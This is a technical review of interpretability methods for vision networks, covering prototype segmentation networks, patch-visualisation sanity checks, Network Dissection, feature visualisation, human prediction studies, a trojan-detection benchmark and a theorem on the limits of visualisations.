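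In *Segmentation Ability Map*, He, Feng and colleagues (2022) use this calculation to examine a trained U-Net. They call their method ProtoSeg, but it is unrelated to the network of the same name described below. They use the U-Net's own output as the mask B, so each image gets its own pair of averages. They then relabel each pixel using the features of a single layer and compare the result with the experts' outline using the Dice score. A high score means that the layer's features already separate the object from its surroundings.

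On five medical datasets, the score generally rose from the early layers to the late ones, with a dip in the middle, where the grid is coarse. Features from the last hidden layer scored 0.79 for brain tumours, close to the U-Net output's 0.85, but only 0.34 for the pancreas, where the output scored 0.65. One likely reason is that the distance to an average counts all 64 channels equally, whereas the output layer can give the useless ones little or no weight. When He and colleagues scored those channels one at a time, only 20% to 50% of them came close to the output's score.

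A low score can have other causes, though. If the U-Net misses a tumour completely and marks healthy tissue instead, the "tumour" average comes from healthy tissue, and every layer scores badly even if an early layer responded to the tumour.

### Several vectors per class

A single average can fall between two kinds of thing, as it did for red and green peppers. Suppose paint has the features (1, 0), tyres have (0, 1) and road has (1, 3). If half of a car's pixels are paint and half are tyre, the car average is (0.5, 0.5). A tyre pixel has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with this average but 0.95 with road, so it gets the label "road". If the car class instead has separate vectors for paint and tyres, the tyre pixel has a cosine similarity of 1 with the tyre vector and gets the label "car".

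Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation*, build a network on this idea. They point out that an ordinary segmentation network already stores one prototype vector per class, because its last layer computes each logit as the dot product of the pixel's features with a learned list of weights. They replace those weights with several averages per class and label each pixel by the closest one. During training, the program sorts the pixels of each class into clusters, updates the averages, and adjusts the network so that pixels move towards their own average and away from the others. With 800 classes and 512 features, an ordinary last layer has about 0.4 million weights to learn, and ten learned vectors per class would take 4 million, while the averages add no weights to learn.

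The method gives each cluster a roughly equal share of the pixels in a batch so that they don't all join one cluster. With ten clusters, each one holds about a tenth of the car pixels. If number plates make up 1% of those pixels, the cluster that contains them must consist mostly of something else. So the vectors need not correspond to parts of a car, and a rare part is unlikely to get its own vector.

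Zhou and colleagues argue that their network is easier to interpret because each prediction refers to the closest centre. But the centre is a list of numbers that may not match any actual pixel, so someone still has to choose a picture to represent it.

### Vectors tied to training patches

Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *ProtoSeg*, avoid that choice by making every prototype vector equal to the features of one real training patch. Their network adapts ProtoPNet, a classifier from 2019 that compares parts of an image with stored parts of training images. A DeepLab network first computes 64 features at each position. The next layer compares them with ten vectors for each class, using the similarity

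$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where d is the distance between the features and the vector, and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a squared distance of 9 scores only 0.11.

The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the similarities. At the start of training, a vector has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. If a position has similarities of 3 and 1 to two car vectors and 2 to a bus vector, the score for "car" is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 and the score for "bus" is 2 − 2 = 0.

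Training has four stages:

1. Start from a network trained on another large image collection, and train only the new layers, including the prototype vectors.
2. Train everything except the weights of the last layer.
3. Replace each vector with the features of the nearest training patch, and drop duplicates.
4. Retrain the last layer, remove vectors that are not specific to their class, and retrain the last layer again.

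In the first two stages, an additional loss penalises vectors of the same class that respond to the same places. On Cityscapes, it reduced the overlap between the most active regions of such vectors from 58% to 24%, and segmentation accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.2%. On PASCAL VOC, one cat vector responded to the nose, one to the rim of the mouth, one to the neck and another to the cat's outline.

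Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation*, extend this design. DeepLab passes its features through four parallel dilated convolutions with different reach and adds the results. Porta and her co-authors keep the four results apart and learn three vectors per class for each, 12 in all. After tying these vectors to training patches, they combine them into three groups per class. The activation of a group is a weighted geometric mean,

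$$g = \prod_m s_m^{w_m}, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

If a group has two vectors with equal weights and their similarities are both 4, its activation is 4. If the similarities are 4 and 0.01, the activation is 0.2, whereas an ordinary average would be about 2. A group is therefore strongly active only when all of its main members are. For cars, the three groups respond to the lower part, the upper part and the main body.

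The figures below are the mean overlap between predicted and true regions on the test images.

| Network | PASCAL VOC 2012 | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLab without prototypes | 79.70% | 70.40% |
| ProtoSeg | 72.92% | 67.04% |
| Multi-scale groups | 72.35% | 68.52% |

Sacha and colleagues report "no significant decrease in performance" in their introduction, but ProtoSeg scores 6.8 points below the ordinary DeepLab on PASCAL VOC and 3.4 below it on Cityscapes. The comparison is also uneven, because DeepLab started from a network trained on COCO, a segmentation dataset, while the two prototype networks in the table started from ImageNet classification. When ProtoSeg also started from COCO, the gaps grew to 11.0 and 13.6 points. However, ProtoSeg ran without the conditional random field that sharpens DeepLab's boundaries, which may account for some of the gap.

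How much prototypes reduce performance seems to depend on the task. With a U-Net in place of DeepLab, ProtoSeg lost only about two points on microscope images of fly larvae, though the test set had just ten images. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, the multi-scale network scored 34.2% and DeepLab 34.0%, which is a tie given the spread between runs.

The grouped network is also simpler to inspect. In ProtoSeg, the negative weights make the score for "car" depend on the vectors for buses, trees and every other class. Porta and colleagues counted about 134 active vectors per class in ProtoSeg on Cityscapes, and 13 in their own network. They also measured consistency, roughly how reliably a vector responds to the same labelled part in different images. On PASCAL VOC, their network scored 39% and ProtoSeg 35%, but on Cityscapes their network scored 31% and ProtoSeg 34%. Neither network comes close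 to having one vector for each recognisable part.

### What the displayed patch leaves out

A prototype vector is only as informative as the picture shown with it, and the usual way of choosing that picture is crude. ProtoPNet compares the prototype with each position of a coarse grid, enlarges the resulting similarity map to the size of the image and draws a box around the top 5% of values. This method assumes that each grid position depends on the pixels directly beneath it.

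In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) object that in most of the networks used for this purpose, the receptive field of every position covers the whole image. The lowest average coverage they cite is about 70% of the image, for VGG19. They propose a network with smaller receptive fields that displays exactly the region a vector can depend on.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested the displayed patches directly. They blacked out the pixels that a display method ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured what share of the similarity remained. They compared enlargement with PRP (prototypical relevance propagation), which traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, and with a random choice of pixels. ProtoTree is a related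 classifier that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. These are the results for prototypes in networks built on ResNet50:

| Network and photographs | Enlargement | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The enlarged map was hardly better than chance for ProtoTree but reasonable for ProtoPNet. However, part of the drop in similarity for ProtoPNet must come from the black spots themselves, since even random spots reduced the similarity by between a quarter and two fifths.

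The poor display also made ProtoTree look biased, as if it recognised birds by the branches they sit on. With enlargement, 35.4% of its bird prototypes seemed to show background, compared with 0.5% with PRP.

Most of the similarity score comes from a small area of the image, even though large receptive fields mean that it can in principle depend on the whole image. In ProtoPNet with ResNet50, blacking out less than 2% of the pixels, chosen by PRP, removed 80% of the similarity on average. In ProtoTree, the same reduction took about 7% of the pixels. The larger problem is that the box may be in the wrong place.

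One response is to change the display, as Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) do in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* by using PRP for all the prototypes they evaluate. Another is to change the network so that the box becomes accurate. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested networks with an attack that altered only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would lower the prototype's activation most. In ProtoPNet the activation fell by 23.7%. They then trained the network to give similar activations with and without the surroundings, covering random parts of the training images as well. After this training, the same attack lowered the activation by only 1.7%, and the network was no less accurate on unaltered photographs. In another network, ProtoPool,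 the training reduced the drop in activation only from 11.2% to 8.4%. Because the attack uses worst-case changes, it shows that the surroundings can affect the activation, but not how much they do so in ordinary photographs.

All of these tests used classifiers. ProtoSeg compares vectors at every position, which shows where a similarity occurs but not which pixels caused it. Because DeepLab has wide receptive fields, a pixel on a car door could match a car vector partly because of the road below. The grey-filling test for a region's surroundings would work here too, using the similarity instead of the class score.

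Xu-Darme and colleagues also note that two patches can be close in the network's features without looking alike to a person. Even with an accurate box, a viewer may therefore see a shared colour where the network responds to a shared texture.

### Real images for ordinary networks

ProtoSeg and similar methods require training a new network, but other methods use real images to describe the units of a network that is already trained.

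Network Dissection, which Natekar and co-workers applied to their brain-tumour networks, looks for a human label that fits a channel. A program runs many labelled images through the network and marks the positions A where the channel is most active. For each label, which covers positions L, it then computes

$$\frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|}$$

If the channel is most active at 100 positions and the label "wheel" covers 80, with 60 in common, together they cover 120 positions and the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. The label with the highest overlap becomes the channel's description, so the method can only find things that someone has labelled.

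He and colleagues raise a difficulty specific to segmentation. A channel with an activation of 0 on the tumour and 5 everywhere else has zero overlap with "tumour", yet it separates the tumour perfectly, and the next layer can use it with just a negative weight. Their score handles this case because the average activation is 0 on the tumour and 5 elsewhere, and every pixel matches the average for its region.

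A high overlap also doesn't show that the channel affects the output, and neither does a photograph that activates it strongly. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 on a shop window and 4 on a windscreen, but only the windscreen contributes to the score for "car". Ranking by activation would put the shop window first, while ranking by relevance, the activation's estimated contribution to the score, would put the windscreen first. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection*, by Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues, applies relevance-based selection to segmentation networks and uses it to look for predictions that depend on the background. The contribution is estimated using rules for dividing a score among earlier activations. Different rules can give different rankings, so a surprising example still needs to be tested by removing the suspected cause.

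For some networks the division is nearly exact. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, can label pixels with one added linear layer, which computes the score for a class as w · a from the activations a of a patch. If a sparse autoencoder finds feature directions $d_j$ with strengths $z_j$ in that patch, then

$$w \cdot a \approx \sum_j z_j \,(w \cdot d_j)$$

A feature with strength 2 whose direction has a dot product of 1.5 with w adds 3 to the score. The only error comes from the part of a that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studies such features in DINOv2 and reports that segmentation relies on those that detect boundaries. This is consistent with the ProtoSeg vector that followed a cat's outline, and it suggests that prototypes showing only whole objects or parts would miss some of what these networks use.

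### Compared with synthesised images

Gradient ascent gives more direct evidence of what causes a high class score than a photograph in which several objects appear together, although the image prior also affects the result. But a researcher can also intervene on a photograph, for example by covering the road in a street scene and measuring the "car" score again. The result then applies to a realistic input, whereas an image generated from noise may not be realistic. Synthesis has the advantage of searching automatically for changes that nobody thought to try.

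Networks with prototype vectors allow a cleaner intervention, because deleting a vector shows exactly how much the prediction relied on it. But the viewer still depends on the displayed patch to tell what the vector represents.

A search through real images can find a rare case only if the collection contains it. If one street scene in 1,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, a random sample of 500 scenes has about a 61% chance of including none. At that rate, the full Cityscapes training set of 2,975 images would contain about three such scenes, and a set of ten "person" vectors might not include one for them. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, so it is more likely to have one for such a case. Gradient ascent doesn't depend on how often something appears in a collection, but it tends to end at whatever raises the score most, and it missed the potted plant in the trojan contest.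 For a known rare case, collecting a few photographs and seeing which units respond is probably more useful.

The methods also differ in the data they need. Gradient ascent needs only the trained network, although some image priors require photographs. Selection by relevance needs images but no labels, because the network's predictions can define the region. Network Dissection needs outlines for every concept it might report, and these take annotators a long time to draw. ProtoSeg uses outlines that any segmentation network needs for training, but it must keep the training patches to explain its predictions. With medical scans, this could mean showing one patient's images to explain another patient's result.

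## How far the images can be trusted

If an optimised image shows a dog's head, it is tempting to conclude that the unit detects dogs' heads. That conclusion combines four claims:

1. The image strongly activates the unit.
2. The unit responds to what a person sees in the image.
3. The unit responds to nothing else.
4. The network uses the unit this way on real photographs.

Checking whether the image activates the unit takes one pass through the network. The test should use the saved file, because saving rounds the pixel values, which can destroy very fine patterns. The activation is easier to interpret when compared with those from a few thousand photographs.

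The activation might still come from a faint pattern in the fur or the background rather than from the dog's head. If the head matters, covering it should lower the activation, and pasting it onto another background should not. People can also study the image and then predict how the unit will respond to photographs they haven't seen. If they do no better than chance, the image hasn't helped them understand the unit.

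It is much harder to establish that the unit responds to nothing else, because that claim covers every possible image. However many images agree with it, one counterexample would refute it. Görgün and colleagues describe a ResNet50 channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that responds to both mattresses and race cars. They found the separate themes by clustering image patches and making one picture per cluster. This is a good way to find counterexamples, but it can only find themes that occur in the patches.

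For the claim about real photographs to hold, photographs must activate the unit through the same features as the visualisation, and the unit's activation must affect the output. Path similarity tests the first condition indirectly, and the 2017 method mostly failed that test. Testing the second condition requires changing the activation.

An image can correctly show something a channel responds to but miss what the channel mostly detects in practice. Suppose a channel's activation is the larger of 10 times the amount of cat face and 9 times the amount of car grille in the image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring image shows a cat face, and the channel does respond to cat faces. But it also responds to grilles, and in a network that labels street scenes, where cats are rare, it would work almost entirely as a grille detector.

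### Predicting a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can predict activations from pictures. Participants saw reference images that activated one channel of InceptionV1 either strongly or weakly. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the channel more. The references were either photographs or images made with the 2017 method.

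The main experiment had 10 participants. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and 3.7 seconds faster on average when they answered correctly. A second experiment with 23 participants replicated the result and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With one reference image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

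A simple model makes these percentages easier to compare. If a person knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

An accuracy of 82% then corresponds to k = 64%, and 92% to k = 84%. Synthesised images clearly helped. Badly chosen channels do not explain their lower score, because channels picked by hand for their clear visualisations did not score significantly better than random ones.

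The task was easy by design, since the two photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. It may also have favoured photographs as references. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a participant could match one photograph of a dog with another and be right without knowing that the eyes matter. The main argument for optimising images is that they separate what causes a channel's response from what merely appears alongside the cause, and this task hardly tests that.

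Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test whether feature visualisations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more. To choose correctly and reliably, they had to know which part of the photograph affected the activation most.

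The study involved 323 crowd workers and two experts, its two first authors. Each crowd worker took part in only one of five reference conditions: synthesised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or no references.

| References | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 82% | 67% |
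| Photographs or variants of them | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

The abstract gives 68% for synthesised images in the second task, a negligible difference. By the know-or-guess formula, people knew the answer in about a third of trials with synthesised images and in a fifth with no references. Evidently they could guess quite often which square covered something important, for example because it hid the main object.

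Synthesised images did not outperform photographs here, though they should have if they isolate causes better. The uncertainty of three to five points on each figure means that a small advantage could exist. The result doesn't show that the synthesised images misrepresent the causes, because people may have had trouble finding in a photograph what they saw in an abstract pattern. Either problem would make the images less useful to someone relying on them to understand a network.

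### Larger networks and newer methods

Both studies used InceptionV1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers sampled about 84 units at random from each network and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

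Accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks when photographs were the references. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder to interpret. Synthesised images helped less than photographs in every network, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. That network's synthesised images were still significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

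For synthesised images, scores also tended to fall as the networks' classification accuracy rose. This may be due as much to the 2017 method as to the networks, because researchers had refined it mostly on GoogLeNet and it produces a lot of noise on newer designs. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each unit, but noted that vision transformers had no generally accepted method.

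Their most worrying result came from a slightly harder version of the task, tested on two networks, in which they replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These photographs still activated the unit very strongly by ordinary standards, since only 10,000 in a collection of a million would activate it more strongly. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesised references, and it also fell sharply with photographs as references.

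The harder task would be unfair if the unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to something else just below. The researchers found no separate groups in the activations, which tapered off smoothly. This is only weak evidence that the task was fair, because a unit can respond to two themes with overlapping strength, as the invented channel does with cat faces and grilles. Either way, the images did not help people predict the unit's response beyond the extremes, which counts against treating them as a summary of what the unit does.

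*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) confirms that better networks are not automatically easier to interpret. It studied sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers. Participants predicted where a feature would be active in a new image, or described in words what it represented. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people. The four models trained for general use, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were less interpretable than supervised classifiers of the same size, and interpretability was unrelated to performance on any benchmark. The prediction task would suit segmentation networks especially well, since their outputs are maps.

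Newer synthesis methods have had fewer tests with people. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers how well a picture matched a given word, and how well it matched photographs that strongly activate an inner unit. VITAL did best on both questions. But it builds its pictures for inner units by matching the activations of such photographs, so the second question largely tests whether the method achieved its own aim. VITAL also did best when participants described a picture in their own words without being told the class, a task closer to how people use the pictures in practice.

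A separate study with 42 participants followed the protocol of earlier work, including the experiment with covered squares. It used four class outputs and nine inner units of ResNet50.

| Method | Correct, class outputs | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class outputs and 126 for inner units. If so, VITAL leads MACO by 3 answers for class outputs and 8 for inner units. The lead for inner units is about 1.9 standard errors if the answers are independent. Even the Fourier method scored close to 90%, so the questions must have been easy, which leaves little room for a better method to score higher. The scores cover only synthesised images, so they don't show whether VITAL's images now work as well as photographs. A test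 at the 99th percentile that included photographs for comparison would be more informative.

### Finding planted features

In the human studies, nobody knew in advance what the units responded to. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) created a benchmark by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet50, so that the triggers were known. The 2024 trojan competition developed from this benchmark.

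| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

For each trojan, the researchers made 100 images with each of nine synthesis methods and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Participants saw these images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Of the 1,000 participants, 900 saw images from a single method (100 per method) and 100 saw images from all nine.

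No method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. The Fourier version of feature visualisation was among the worst and showed no convincing sign of success. A version that used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position was among the best. Both versions maximised the class logit and were tested on the same trojans, so the difference must come from how they represent the image. This is another reason not to read much into a feature's absence from a prototype.

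Visualising the ten inner units that most affected the wrong class worked less well than visualising the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together detect a trigger, and that most of the chosen units show features unrelated to it. This makes it harder to understand a class by looking at its units one by one.

Three other methods did about as well as the best feature visualisation. Two of them use an image generator to search for adversarial patches. The third searches real photographs for patches that the network treats like the synthetic ones. Showing all the images together gave the highest score, but the gain was not statistically significant. No method revealed the style triggers.

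Half of the patch and style trojans worked only in images of one class. For example, a strawberry made the network classify a red wolf as a "goose", but had no such effect in images of other classes. The adversarial methods started from images of the right class, whereas feature visualisation started from noise and would have had to produce both the wolf and the strawberry. Real failures may also depend on such combinations.

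The benchmark was easier than looking for unknown faults, because participants had a list of eight options and planted associations tend to be unusually strong. But it included only 12 trojans, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on it counts against a method. They also tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch trigger, and most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did, so the difficulty isn't limited to synthesised images.

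### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues prove that better optimisation can't guarantee a solution to these problems. Their proof assumes a perfect visualisation, which gives the inputs with the highest and lowest activation and the exact activation at both. Pixel values and activations all lie between 0 and 1. They then ask how well a user, who may interpret this information in any way, can predict the activation for some other input.

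An input with a single pixel x is enough to see the problem. Take two units:

$$f_1(x) = 0.02x + 1.96\max(0,\, x - 0.5)$$

$$f_2(x) = 1.98x - 1.96\max(0,\, x - 0.5)$$

Both units have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.5 the first unit's activation is 0.01 and the second's is 0.99. Any prediction the user makes for x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of the two units. Someone who always guesses 0.5, without looking at any visualisation, is never wrong by more than 0.5. The user also can't tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

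The units in this example are simple. Each is piecewise linear, always rises with x, and needs only a few operations that any ordinary network contains. The general proof uses almost the same pair, with flat stretches that make the error exactly half the range. It shows that for nearly every unit there is another with the same visualisation for which the prediction fails. These are the results for different kinds of prior knowledge about the unit:

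| Known about the unit | Can the user predict the activation? | Can the user tell if it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Part of a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| A limit on how fast the activation changes | No | Only if the limit is low |
| Linear, several inputs | No | No |
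| Linear, one input | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes |

The limit on the rate of change has to be very low to rule out the proof. A unit that rises from its minimum to its maximum needs a certain average slope. Once the limit allows twice that slope, the proof applies, because the unit can stay low for the first half of the distance and rise in the second, or rise in the first half and then stay high. Adversarial examples show that real networks can change their output far faster than this.

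The optimised input for the linear unit 3x₁ + 4x₂ was a copy of its weights, but that result depended on limiting the input's length. The proof of failure for linear units limits only each pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that penalising or limiting the image differently could restore the guarantee for linear units. For deep networks, they suggest building in stronger structure, such as making units behave more linearly.

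They tested that idea on 84 units of InceptionV1 by starting gradient ascent from photographs and measuring how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure of linearity, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary, which seems fair.

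The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that predictions usually fail. It concerns the worst error over all possible inputs, including noise that no camera would produce. Its assumption about training is also very weak, because the training data may be anything. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs are a much narrower group, and nobody knows how often training on such data produces pairs like the one above. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, but point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn.

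The theorem is consistent with the 82% accuracy in the first human study. It allows people to be right about many units, as long as they would be wrong about others with the same visualisation. Human studies provide some evidence about which situation is common in trained networks, and suggest that people's interpretations are fairly reliable for photographs at the extremes and poor for the rest.

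The theorem also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, since two units can share the same top photographs and respond differently to all other images. The case for preferring photographs therefore rests on the experiments, not the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

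### The comparison with test sets

Tagade and Rumbelow defend their prototypes by arguing that test sets give no guarantee on unseen inputs either. This is true in the worst case, because two networks can agree on every test image and disagree on all others, just as f₁ and f₂ agree at 0 and 1.

But a test set does provide a weaker guarantee that a visualisation lacks. If someone draws 10,000 test images at random from some source, a standard statistical bound puts the measured accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the accuracy on all images from that source, with 95% confidence. The bound requires no assumptions about the network, but it applies to future images only if they come from the same source. An optimised image isn't a random sample, so no similar calculation can show how well it represents the unit's other responses.

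People can, however, write down a prediction based on the visualisation and test it on randomly chosen photographs. The statistical bound then applies to the prediction. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion, and always together with real examples.

The defence is strongest for failures that the test set doesn't cover. If no test photograph shows a baseball next to a whale, test accuracy can't reveal that adding a baseball makes the classifier label the whale a shark. A visualisation might reveal it, and one confirmed failure would prove the fault exists. But the visualisation can't rule out other faults, so the comparison with test sets supports using prototypes to look for problems, but not to certify that a network has none.

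### A road image that contains cars

Suppose someone takes a network that labels street scenes and optimises an image to maximise the mean "road" logit over a region M in the lower half of the image. The result is a grey surface with several car-like shapes on it. These shapes don't necessarily mean that the network relies on cars to recognise road.

The image activates the unit if its mean "road" logit in M is high compared with the logits for real road, for example if the image scores 11 and correctly labelled road in photographs usually scores 9. A high score does not show whether the cars contribute to it, since the grey surface could account for all of it.

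Unlike a classifier, a segmentation network labels each part of the image, so its output provides a quick check on the shapes. If the network labels them "car", it treats them much as the viewer does. If it labels them "road", they probably contain some texture or shadow that raises the "road" score directly, and their resemblance to cars may be a coincidence. Low "road" logits inside the shapes would suggest that any contribution they make comes through their effect on the surface around them.

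One can test whether the car shapes contribute by painting over them with the surrounding grey texture and measuring the logit again, only at positions outside the shapes. A fall from 11 to 10.8 would mean that the cars hardly matter, whereas a fall to 7 would mean that they do. Replacing them with boxes of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to cars. If it is, the image supports the conclusion that cars can raise the "road" score nearby. The network may still not need cars, and other features, such as kerbs and lane markings, might raise the score equally well.

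The most important evidence has to come from photographs. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that explanations of vision models should be testable in controlled experiments and allow precise intervention. Four follow-up tests would meet that standard.

Editing real images can test whether a segmentation network relies on cars to recognise road. One edit removes the cars from street photographs, and the other adds cars to photographs of empty roads. The test compares the "road" logits before and after each edit, at pixels that show road in both versions. If the network relies on cars, removing them should lower the score and adding them should raise it. If both edits lower the score, the likely cause is traces of the editing. Recording the labels as well as the logits shows whether the edits also change the classification. If the "road" logit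 falls from 9 to 7 while the strongest rival class stays at 3, the cars affect the score but no label changes. The effect would matter more where the margin is small, perhaps on snow or at night.

Ablation can test whether a hidden channel that responds to cars carries their effect on the "road" logits. Researchers set the channel's activation to its average over many photographs, then measure the logits with and without cars in view. If the channel carries the effect, the difference between the two should be smaller than in the unmodified network. The "road" output itself is not a useful target, because switching it off would stop the network from labelling anything as road.

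The network may still use the channel even if removing it doesn't change the score. Suppose the score equals the larger of two channels' activations, and both are 5. Removing either channel leaves the score at 5, while removing both lowers it to 0. Raising the channel's activation is a useful additional test. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) does this with a blank white image, so that a language model connected to the network can describe the feature without being influenced by the contents of a photograph. In the street scene, one could raise the car channel's activation beside an empty stretch of road and check whether the "road" logit there goes up.

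An image optimised for the class "road" may contain cars. Repeating the optimisation from, say, ten random starting images shows whether they recur. If cars appear in only one of the results, they are probably an accident of that run. If they appear in all ten, they could still come from the image prior, which is the same in every run. Optimising for "building" or "sky" with identical settings provides a control. If cars appear there too, they have little to do with "road".

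Choosing one image to represent all the runs also needs care. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the run with the highest activation did not give the clearest face. The paper recommends looking at several runs to choose one. But someone who expects a face or a car will tend to choose the image that shows it most clearly, so it is safer to publish all the runs.

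**Checking against real examples.** A good sample of street photographs covers the full range of "road" scores and includes empty roads, car parks and cars on grass. The highest-scoring photographs alone are not enough, because most will contain cars whether or not the network relies on them. Someone who believes that cars matter could then look at 50 random pairs of road photographs, matched for lighting and surface, and predict from the cars alone which has the higher "road" score. Guessing would give about 25 correct, with a standard error of 3.5, so 35 correct would be good evidence. The pairs should be random because, in the 2023 study, synthesised images were of almost no help once the photographs were slightly less extreme.
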